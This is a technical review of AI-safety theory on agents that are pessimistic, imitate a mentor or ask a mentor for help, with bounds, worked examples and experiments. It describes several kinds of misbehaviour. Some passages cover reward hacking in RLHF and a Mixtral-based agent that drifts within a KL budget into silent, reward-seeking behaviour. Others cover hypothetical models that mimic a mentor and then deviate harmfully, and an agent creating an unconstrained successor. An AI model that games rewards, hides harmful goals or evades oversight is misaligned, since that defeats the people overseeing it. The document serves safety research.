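Even a small probability of very low reward can trigger an override. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger an override.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent, which can have several mentors, learns to do about as well as the best of them. Its regret over T steps is of order T^(2/3+ε) for any ε above zero. More precisely, they count the steps from which a mentor with a non-negligible chance of being selected would do better than the agent by at least ε, and this number grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Cohen and Hutter's agent has no such rate.

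Mentors still have to act often under this exploration schedule. If γ is 0.99, a mentor has about a 1% chance of taking over at each step around step one million and then stays in control for 230 steps, so mentors choose about 70% of the actions. Their share falls to 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

### Recognizing a new situation

The agent needs a way to tell which situations are new, since it never meets exactly the same history twice. Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic introduced in 2017. Stopping complexity is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly the present moment. A patient's first dose of a new drug has a low stopping complexity, because "halt when the patient first gets this drug" is a short program. The 40,000th dose of an old drug usually has a higher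 one, because the program has to specify which dose to halt at.

For every such program, the prior includes a world-model that simulates the environment, runs the program alongside it, and gives a reward of −L forever once the program halts. Like the rival in Cohen and Hutter's proof, this model fits all the past data. The model has more weight when the program is shorter. If the stopping complexity is low enough, this weight lowers the expected reward to −1 and a mentor takes over.

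Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that decides whether E has just occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

the agent never causes E until one of the mentors has done so. C is a constant that depends on the programming language behind the prior. This guarantee has no failure probability and doesn't depend on the weight of the true environment.

A larger L requires more than one precedent. The agent can cause the n-th occurrence of E only if n · (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L / 2^(K(E)+C). If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the first 36 occurrences must all happen while a mentor is in control.

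### What a large L costs

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of safety overrides over the agent's whole life is at most

L · ln(1/w_μ) / (1 − γ),

where w_μ is the prior weight of the true environment. Since this number is finite, overrides become rarer and rarer, but the limit is proportional to L. The table assumes that γ is 0.99 and that the environment takes only 100 bits to describe, which is unrealistically simple.

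| L | Largest K(E) + C covered | Limit on expected safety overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 10 bits | 7.1 million |
| 2²⁰ | 20 bits | 7.3 billion |
| 2³⁰ | 30 bits | 7.4 trillion |

Every extra bit of protection doubles the limit. At one action per second, 7.3 billion overrides would take a mentor about 230 years. Ebtekar and Cohen don't estimate C. If C were 100, even the simplest events would require an L above 10³⁰.

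The actual number of overrides could be far below this limit, but it must also increase with L. "The agent takes an action" is a very simple event that occurs at every step. By the rule about repeated occurrences, a mentor must therefore choose every action for an initial period that grows almost in proportion to L.

A large L also weakens the performance guarantee. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the sum, over T steps, of the squared difference between the best mentor's expected reward and the agent's. No difference is greater than 1, so the sum can't exceed T, and a bound above T adds no information. One term of their bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), which for L = 2²⁰ is below T only after about 3 × 10³⁸ steps. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Ebtekar and Cohen write that only experiments can show whether the balance between performance and safety is acceptable for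 real tasks.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can run either agent on a realistic problem. Cohen and Hutter's is practical only for very simple sets of world-models, and no program can compute the Golden Handcuffs agent's decisions exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen cite research suggesting that neural networks succeed because they approximate the same kind of preference for simple explanations. If this is right, existing training methods might be adapted to approximate these agents. But an approximation could lose the guarantees, which depend on models with tiny weights. A neural network that ignored every possibility with a probability below one in a million would behave almost normally but lack the protection.

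Pessimism also blocks new events that would be beneficial. If curing a disease takes a treatment that no mentor would try, the Golden Handcuffs agent won't try it either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe.

Cohen's later post *safety cases for pessimism* proposes making the agent pessimistic only about particular questions, such as whether it is lying, and neutral about the rest. The agent could then disregard far-fetched possibilities, such as God hating people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Cohen adds that an agent too pessimistic to act would fail gracefully. But the narrower approach requires the designer to know which questions matter, and the original theorem was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

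Both performance results assume that the agent's world-models include the true environment. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the set includes every computable environment, but the true environment may then start with a very small weight, which weakens their safety bound. The Golden Handcuffs safety proof doesn't rely on the assumption, because it uses only the agent's own prior. If the true environment were missing, the agent might perform badly or constantly hand over control, but it still wouldn't be the first to cause a sufficiently simple event.

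Neither agent is safer than its mentors. If a mentor causes a catastrophe, the theorems no longer protect against it. Mentors must choose safe actions themselves, though they don't have to recognize every dangerous action the agent might take. Choosing safely can be hard for a mentor who takes over halfway through a task. For example, a careful doctor who would never prescribe a certain combination of drugs might have no safe option left for a patient whom the agent has already started on one of them. Ebtekar and Cohen say that research is needed on whether mentors can act safely under these conditions.

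The agent might also create a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who then overrides the original agent might be unable to stop the new one. Ebtekar and Cohen leave this problem open. If launching a successor is a simple and unprecedented event, their theorem implies that the agent won't do it before a mentor does. But an agent that writes software may already have launched thousands of harmless programs, and a rule that distinguishes the dangerous one from them could be very long, in which case the event would not be simple.

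### Pessimism in neural networks

The most direct attempt to build Cohen and Hutter's agent is the software project *Pessimistic Agents*, by j-bernardi. The agent estimates a range of possible long-run rewards for each action and uses a value near the bottom of that range. The developers report a working proof of concept for environments with few states. They list one neural-network version as unfinished and another as on hold.

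*safety cases for pessimism* outlines a method for larger systems. An adversary trains a world-model to give the agent as little reward as possible while still explaining past observations almost as well as the best available model. The agent then practises in this simulated world, where it can try new actions and be punished for them without doing real damage. The more accuracy the adversary may sacrifice, the more pessimistic the agent becomes. The argument depends on the adversary finding the dangerous models that the exact theory would include.

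Researchers have tested related ideas on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model finds responses that score well without being good.

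One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the scores are versions of one formula. If r is the score from a randomly chosen reward model, the pessimistic score is

−b · ln(average of e^(−r/b)).

A large b gives the average score, and as b approaches zero the result approaches the lowest score. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The average is 0.6, while the formula gives 0.18 for b = 1 and −0.68 for b = 0.2. The third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. It matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a bell curve, but here, with b = 0.2, it gives −1.18, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

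Disagreement is useful only if the reward models make different mistakes. Cohen and Hutter's top set is certain to include the rival model if β is high enough and the true model keeps enough weight. But ten networks trained on the same data may all overrate the same bad response. Hahami and colleagues therefore stress that the spread of scores must reflect the real uncertainty.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) use a method closer to Cohen's adversary. They repeatedly sample several responses, pick the one their reward model scores highest, and train the model to score these picks lower relative to ordinary responses. The model must still predict the human comparisons well, so it can lower a score only where those comparisons allow it. On a summarization task, the highest-scoring response beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the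 original reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize unfamiliar responses instead. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. If the network does badly on a new response, that response is probably unusual, so they subtract the size of the error from the response's score. In their test, a small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the system chose the one with the highest score.

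| Test | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The figures are the share of correct choices among 512 answers. Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K questions. On the other two tests, the penalty still helped, but the system did better without the reward model, because a penalty for unfamiliarity can't repair a reward model whose scores no longer identify good answers.

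Larger versions of the novelty detector reproduced the features more accurately than the small network did, but improved the choice of answers less. Yu and colleagues explain that a larger network can become good at reproducing even unfamiliar features, so it no longer detects them as unfamiliar.

These language-model methods have no mentor. Yu and colleagues' system returns the answer with the highest adjusted score even if all 512 answers look strange. Cohen and Hutter's agent would instead ask for help if every option might earn no reward.

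## Bayesian learners that imitate or explore through a mentor

An imitator needs no rewards, because it only tries to do what its mentor would do. It can still cause harm, since one mistake may lead to situations that the mentor would never reach, where the imitator has nothing to copy. Earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that the environment restarts, so that mistakes have no lasting effects. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop that assumption and let the imitator query its mentor at any time.

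### Acting only as far as the leading models agree

The imitator has a numbered list of models, possibly infinite, that predict the mentor's choices from the whole history. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these leading models gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
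3. These probabilities can add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it queries the mentor, who chooses the action.

Suppose an imitator has two models of how a doctor chooses between two drugs, and α is 0.01, so both models count as leading.

| | Posterior weight | Drug A | Drug B | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 90% | 10% | |
| Model 2 | 30% | 60% | 40% | |
| Imitator | | 60% | 10% | 30% |

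If model 1 is correct, a patient gets drug B with probability 10% + 30% × 10% = 13%, compared with 10% if the doctor made every decision. In general, if the imitator queries with probability θ and the true model is among the leading ones, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the mentor, so an action the mentor would never take still has probability zero.

Only the mentor's choices change the weights. If model 1 is correct, model 2 drops out after about 17 queries on average, spread over nearly 60 patients. The imitator then stops asking and prescribes exactly as the doctor would. If model 2 is correct, an unlucky series of prescriptions could eliminate it, and the imitator would then stop asking and never discover its mistake. The probability that the true model ever drops out is at most α divided by its prior weight, here 0.01/0.3 = 3.3%. A lower α reduces this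 risk but leads to more queries.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agency with three clients. For each restaurant recommendation, the mentor randomly decided four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, using probabilities that suited the client. A client quit if the recommendations clearly didn't follow those probabilities. The imitator started with 531,441 models of the mentor. In 20 runs of about 12,300 recommendations each, it queried the mentor an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

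### Bounds on queries and rare events

If θₜ is the probability of a query at step t, A the number of actions and w the prior weight of the true model, Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θₜ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

S = (A/α³) · (24/w + 12).

As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the query rate falls toward zero, but the total number of queries can still grow without limit. If the rate at step t were 1/√t, the cubes of the rates would add up to only 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

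The bound is also very loose. In the two-drug example with model 1 correct, S is about 93 million. That would allow the imitator to keep querying at a rate of 30% for 3.4 billion patients, although it needs fewer than 60 on average.

Another theorem limits how much more likely the imitator can make an event. If the event has a very small probability p under the mentor over t steps, its probability under the imitator is at most roughly t²S/(ln(1/p))³, as long as the true model stays among the leading ones. For 100 patients in the example, this bound is below 1 only if p is less than about 10⁻⁴²³³, while the chance that the doctor prescribes drug B to all 100 is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for things the mentor would practically never do. It also assumes that an action has the same effect whether the imitator or the mentor takes it.

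Cohen and colleagues think better bounds may be possible. They think the main weaknesses of their results are that the list must contain the true model of the mentor, which is often unrealistic when the mentor is a person, and that the designer must estimate that model's prior weight to choose α.

### Can harmful hypotheses hide?

Training might select a model that has goals of its own, and Cohen argued in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that this method limits what such a model can do. The model could predict the mentor correctly until it has gained enough weight, then predict a harmful action at a chosen moment so that the imitator takes it. One example from the discussion is a model that simulates an alien civilization whose members realize they are in a simulation.

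Suppose a harmful model predicts that the doctor will prescribe a fatal dose. The true model gives this a probability of zero, so if the true model is among the leading models, the imitator can't give the dose on its own. It asks the doctor instead, and the doctor's answer refutes the harmful model.

The debate was mainly about how many queries this would take. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined N decisions and N hypotheses about a predictable mentor, with only one hypothesis true. On one decision, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. The learner can't tell whether the hypothesis that disagrees is the true one, so it has to ask about every decision. The number of queries then grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a realistic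 model of a person.

Cohen agreed that the number of queries could grow this fast, and that his own bound allowed even faster growth, but he found the example implausible. Most false models are bad predictors, so he expected each early query to eliminate a large share of them. After that, the number of further queries would depend on the weight of the harmful models relative to the true one.

Christiano replied that this ratio could also be enormous. If the models are a trillion bits long, the true one could easily be 100 bits longer than a harmful one, which would make the ratio 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

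Cohen expected the true model to be simpler than a harmful one, because a harmful model has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to deviate. But Christiano pointed out that part of a program can take more bits to describe than the whole. A short program might generate a detailed model of a person and then run it, even though describing that model directly would take a longer program. He added that if Cohen were right, a learner could use the simplest model and wouldn't need to ask for help. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

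They also disagreed about timing. Cohen thought that many harmful models would choose the same important moments, so one query could refute many of them. No model gains anything by getting itself ruled out just to use up the mentor's time. Christiano objected that competent models would avoid moments when the imitator is sure to ask. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested that harmful models might cooperate by copying the true model perfectly until the true model dropped out of the leading set. Cohen answered that a low enough α prevents this. That is true with high probability, but choosing such an α again requires an estimate of w.

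The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy proposed a way to reduce the number of queries. Suppose the mentor is predictable and has two possible actions. The designer assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all harmful hypotheses together have at most ε. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. It then acts without querying the mentor when the hypotheses predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, or when all the remaining hypotheses predict the same action. In the first case, the majority would be the same without the harmful hypotheses.

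At first, each query eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once that weight falls to about ε, each query removes at least one hypothesis of weight at least δ. The total number of queries is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is about 7 + 10 = 17 queries, ignoring constants. The enumeration algorithm could need up to 999 queries for 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses.

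Christiano accepted that this settled the number of queries for a predictable mentor. For a mentor who acts partly at random, he expected the number to grow as (ε/δ)². He still worried that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and that many AI systems might stop and wait for help at the same time.

Limited computing power is another problem. Training a neural network usually produces one good hypothesis, not all the plausible ones. Christiano pointed out that running ε/δ hypotheses instead of one multiplies the computation needed for every decision by ε/δ. Kosoy hoped that efficient algorithms could consider several plausible hypotheses. One of her ideas was to take each prediction, train a rival model that gives the opposite answer, and compare how easily the two models learn. She described her ideas about neural networks as speculation.

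Another commenter objected that Cohen had avoided the problem by assuming that a trained network is a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models that may be harmful. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought that most of the danger comes from the ways real training isn't Bayesian, which the theorem doesn't cover.

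### Delegating risky exploration

A perfect imitator does only as well as its mentor, and learning to do better usually requires exploration. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a proof that in fully general environments, an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy the agent.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this with a stronger assumption about the mentor. In every situation, the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and has a probability greater than some ε of taking the best action. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behavior. The environment has finitely many states. The agent then repeats these steps:

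1. It picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the mentor.
3. After each step, it updates the weights and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off η.

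Suppose a doctor gives 90% of patients a drug with an average reward of 0.7 and the other 10% one that averages 0.9, but never uses a third drug, which can be fatal. If the agent always delegated to the doctor, its average reward would be 0.72. Instead, it can delegate until it has ruled out every hypothesis in which the doctor never uses the better drug, learn from the rewards that this drug is best, and then give it to everyone. It doesn't try the fatal drug as long as the true hypothesis remains, because under that hypothesis the doctor never uses it. But if the doctor never used the better drug either, the agent couldn't adopt it.

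On average, each delegation gives the agent at least a minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is true. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep delegating forever. Without the cut-off η, a very unlikely hypothesis could force it to ask about a harmless action repeatedly. The cut-off also creates a small risk, at most η(N − 1), of discarding the true hypothesis. For N = 10 and η = 0.001, this limit is 0.9%. If the agent does discard the true hypothesis, it could fall into a trap.

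Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, not against the mentor. The agent effectively plans 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Her bound on total regret grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. If the horizon is 16 times as long, the bound on total regret is 8 times as high, so the bound on average regret per step halves, while the number of delegations only doubles.

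This is a much stronger performance guarantee than an imitator can have, but it covers only simple problems. With 10 hypotheses, 3 actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound is uninformative unless the agent plans at least 30 million steps ahead, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. The bound also grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses.

### Staying close to an imitation

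RLHF usually combines rewards with imitation, because developers penalize the language model for moving too far from a base model trained to predict human text. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/β) over actions taken by the new policy π, where β is the base policy. If π always takes an action that has a probability of 1% under β, the divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If π ever takes an action that has a probability of zero under β, the divergence is infinite.

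If the base policy were the trusted mentor, this would prevent the agent from doing anything the mentor never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this guarantee can fail when the base policy is only a Bayesian imitation of the mentor. Suppose a doctor never prescribes a certain drug, but the imitator gives it a 1% probability because it is uncertain. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the doctor.

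The proof uses models that change their behavior after a new event E, like the rival in Cohen and Hutter's theorem on unprecedented events. For every model of the mentor, the imitator's list also contains a version that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues near-maximal reward. Both versions fit all the past data. If the changed version takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator must assign a probability of at least 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million, to the mentor behaving this way. The agent can therefore switch to the reward-seeking policy for a total penalty of at most ln 2²⁰ = 13.9 nats, however long it continues. Uncertainty about new events makes Cohen and Hutter's agent cautious, but here it keeps the penalty for drastic behavior small.

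More training data hardly helps. It changes only how simple the remaining new events are, not the penalty for switching after a given one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the base policy for the teacher. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, or pieces of text, and the agent could deviate from Mixtral by up to 10 or 20 nats in total.

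With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then stayed silent too. Each silent reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short replies left room for more of them. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently.

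A policy that always does something the base model, Mixtral, does once in 22,000 conversations has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has such a silent teacher, so the agent was probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7%.

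The teacher's silence is unhelpful but hardly catastrophic. The experiment also doesn't show that the best ways to earn reward are generally simple, which the theorem assumes. It does show that a small average number of nats per token can be misleading. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as common as in shorter ones for the 10-nat agent and more common for the 20-nat agent.

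### Regularizing to an imitator that asks

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the divergence from the 2021 imitator instead. As long as the true model is among its leading models, this imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the mentor would. Lower base probabilities increase the divergence, so any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the mentor. If the agent might do something the mentor would never do, the divergence is infinite.

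But sometimes no policy is close enough to the imitator. In the two-drug example, the imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.7, so even the closest policy diverges from it by −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 nats per patient. If the models kept disagreeing, a total limit of 10 nats would be reached after 28 patients. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent choose no action and ask the mentor.

Staying close to a human mentor may also prevent an agent from reaching the best superhuman performance. Nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently with a large language model. Several trained models could be used to approximate the leading set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that those models cover every relevant explanation of the mentor's behavior.

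## Asking when a situation is unlike earlier ones

The Bayesian agents described so far have to keep a posterior over possible worlds or mentors, which is rarely feasible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues instead measure the distance between situations. Their agent acts alone when the mentor has already shown it what to do in a similar situation, and otherwise asks.

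### Survival as a product

At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or queries the mentor, who shows the right action for that input. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run. Even with a payoff of 0.9999 at every step, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is only 37%.

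Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. This definition is too lenient if the mentor is bad. A mentor who survives each step with probability 0.999 has a 0.0045% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, so even the most reckless agent has a regret of at most 0.0045%. Plaut and colleagues therefore also use a stricter version, the difference between the logarithms of the two chances. An agent half as likely to survive as its mentor then has a regret of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however good or bad the mentor is. They add that perhaps nobody should use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

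The agent never observes payoffs. If nothing bad happens, it can't tell whether it took a risk of one in ten or one in a million. Queries are its only source of information, and it has to apply the answers to inputs it has never seen.

What allows it to do this is an assumption called local generalization. Let x be the current input and x′ an earlier one. The assumption is that

|payoff in x of the mentor's action for x − payoff in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′),

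where L is a constant. Suppose the inputs are spots on X-rays, described only by their size, and L is 0.01 per millimetre. If the mentor ignored a 3 mm spot, then treating a 3.1 mm spot the same way lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001 compared with what the mentor would do.

This restriction matters only where the mentor switches from one action to another. If a doctor ignores spots below 5 mm and orders a biopsy for larger ones, ignoring a spot of 5.01 mm may add at most 0.0002 to the risk, because the doctor would ignore one of 4.99 mm. Both actions must therefore be almost equally safe near the point where the mentor switches.

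### Why the mentor's behavior must be simple

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's queries grow more slowly than the number of steps T, its worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly doesn't survive even though the mentor certainly would. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and the whole list of inputs in advance.

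The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. A coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong one has the same payoff at the edges of the section, but in the middle its payoff falls as low as local generalization permits. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, knowing the right action in one section doesn't help predict the right action in the next.

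Suppose an agent makes 1,000 queries in a million steps, L is 1, and there are 10,000 sections. The agent makes no queries in at least 9,000 of the sections and can only guess there, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 0.000025, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

The proof requires the number of sections to be between the number of queries and the number of steps, T. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could query every one, but with a million, the wrong action would be so close to harmless that even an agent that was always wrong would survive more than 60% of the time. A suitable number exists whenever the number of queries grows more slowly than T.

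The mentor in this proof follows a rule with thousands of unrelated parts, and the number of parts grows with T. An agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues allow two cases:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, and an adversary may choose the inputs.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the adversary chooses only a distribution for each input. No region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if inputs were spread evenly. With σ = 0.01, for example, the limit is 100 times.

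The second case covers many classes, such as thresholds, on which an adversary who chooses each input exactly can force an ordinary online learner to make any number of mistakes.

A simple class also isn't enough without local generalization. Suppose the mentor takes an unusual action in only one of the 10,000 sections, and a single mistake is fatal. About 100 of the million inputs will fall in that section, but an agent limited to 1,000 queries has at least a 90% chance of never querying there.

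### Few mistakes, and only cheap ones

The algorithm combines a standard online learner called Hedge with a distance test. Hedge keeps a weight for each candidate policy. If the class is infinite, it uses a finite list of policies that approximates the class. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. With a small probability, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
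2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action that this policy proposes.
3. It finds the nearest precedent, meaning a stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If the precedent is close enough, the agent takes the action. If not, it queries the mentor and stores the answer as a new precedent.

Suppose the mentor has ignored a 3 mm spot and ordered a biopsy for a 6 mm one, and a precedent counts as close if it is within 0.5 mm. The agent ignores a 3.2 mm spot if Hedge selects that action, but asks the mentor if Hedge selects a biopsy, because the nearest biopsy precedent is 2.8 mm away. It asks about a 4.5 mm spot whichever action Hedge selects, because neither precedent is close.

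Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits the harm from each one. When the agent acts alone, it takes an action the mentor took in a similar situation, so by local generalization the added risk is at most L times the permitted distance.

For a million steps, one-dimensional inputs and L = 1, Plaut and colleagues' settings give a permitted distance of 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Hedge makes about 100 mistakes, and each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total is at most about 0.01. The algorithm needs both the distance test and Hedge. Any of the 100 mistakes could be fatal without the distance test. If the agent used the test but not Hedge, it might make a million mistakes at 0.0001 each, and its chance of survival would be about e^(−100).

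The distance test must not trigger too many queries. Plaut and colleagues count queries where Hedge proposes the wrong action as Hedge mistakes, which are rare. These queries can be about nearly identical inputs. The agent asks about the 3.2 mm spot when Hedge proposes a biopsy, for example, even though the mentor has ignored a 3 mm spot. The remaining queries with the same answer are far apart, because the agent doesn't ask when Hedge's proposal matches a nearby precedent, and only a limited number of them can fit into the space.

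### The cost of extra dimensions

If each input consists of n numbers, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. In one dimension, the bounds after a million steps are 0.01 for regret and 100,000 for queries. In ten dimensions, they are about 0.52 and 720,000.

| Dimensions | Regret after a million steps | Share of steps with a query | Steps needed for a regret of 0.01 |
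|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 0.28 | 53% | 10²² |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10⁴² |

To reach a regret of 0.01, a system needs 10,000 times as many steps for each extra dimension, because precedents have to cover the space. If precedents are spaced 0.1 apart, covering a line of length 1 takes about 10 of them, while covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about 10 billion.

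The constants in the bounds also matter. For a class with Littlestone dimension 1 and L = 1, the explicit bound on Hedge's mistakes in the one-dimensional example is about 2,960 instead of 100, and the bound on regret is 0.30 instead of 0.01.

Each step can only add to the total risk, but the total is smaller for longer runs because the designer chooses settings for a planned number of steps, and these are stricter from the start when the run is longer. In one dimension, the permitted distance is 0.0001 for a run of a million steps and 0.00000001 for a run of a trillion.

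A different algorithm gives a better result for simple rules in one dimension. It divides the range of inputs into short intervals, queries once in each interval it encounters, and reuses the answer there. After a set number of uses, it splits the interval in half and asks again if necessary. For example, if the mentor's rule is a threshold on a score between 0 and 1, L is 1, and intervals of length 0.00005 split after 50 uses, the algorithm makes at most 100,000 queries in a million steps and its regret is at most 0.01. These bounds include all constants and hold even if an adversary chooses every input.

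The adversary can still choose inputs closer and closer to the threshold, but there the wrong action is nearly as safe as the right one. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable in their model when an adversary chooses the inputs.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not be useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to Markov decision processes, in which the agent must also collect reward. Some actions may be irreversible, there may be infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent. They adapt an ordinary online learner in three steps.

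**From full feedback to occasional queries.** An ordinary online learner sees the correct answer at every step. Here the learner sees the mentor's action only at a random sample of steps. Its task is to predict the mentor, whose policy belongs to the class, so the setting is realizable even if the mentor is far from optimal. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, the learner therefore makes at most d mistakes with full feedback. If it sees only one answer in 30, the bound becomes 30 times as large, or 30d.

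This step adds the distance test to get from few mistakes to few catastrophes. It works with any suitable learner, whereas the earlier proof was specific to Hedge. For a million steps, one-dimensional inputs, L = 1, d = 1 and a permitted distance of 0.001, the agent makes about 32,000 random queries and, on average, at most 32 mistakes. The total added risk is at most 0.032. The distance test triggers further queries, but fewer than the random ones, ignoring constants.

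The last step, from few catastrophes to high reward, uses the same algorithm. The agent can earn less reward than the mentor by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches, or by reaching worse states than the mentor would have. To bound the loss from reaching worse states, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization for the transitions between states. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar state, the probabilities of the possible next states can change only slightly.

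The proof then uses the fact that the agent never observes payoffs. Its behavior can't depend on them, so the bound from the second step holds for any payoffs that satisfy local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that measure how much the agent's path differs from the mentor's. In the example, the agent is at most 3.2 percentage points more likely than the mentor to be in any given set of states at any given time. If each step has a reward between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most about 32,000 relative to the mentor, out of a possible million.

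If the agent chooses Hell when the mentor would choose Heaven, the mistake counts fully against it, because the comparison starts both from the same initial state. But the bound still allows a 3.2% chance that the agent ruins everything on its first day. That chance approaches zero only as the planned run length T grows, at a rate of about T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. Lost reward and queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so in ten dimensions, an agent could lose 53% of the possible reward over a million steps.

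### Compared with the Bayesian agents

Two earlier papers, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and colleagues, prove bounds on regret in terms of reward when an agent has a mentor and some errors are irreversible. Both assume a finite number of states, and their bounds grow in proportion to that number. With enough time, an agent in such a world can ask about every state. The table compares the newer approach with two Bayesian ones.

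| | Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | Kosoy's delegating agent | Plaut and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must include the truth | A list of world-models and a list of mentor-models | A finite list of hypotheses | A class of policies that the mentor might follow |
| What must link old cases to new ones | The models | The hypotheses | A distance between states |
| Number of states | No limit | Finite | No limit |
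| Compared with | The mentor, from the agent's current state | The best policy, from the start | The mentor, from the start |
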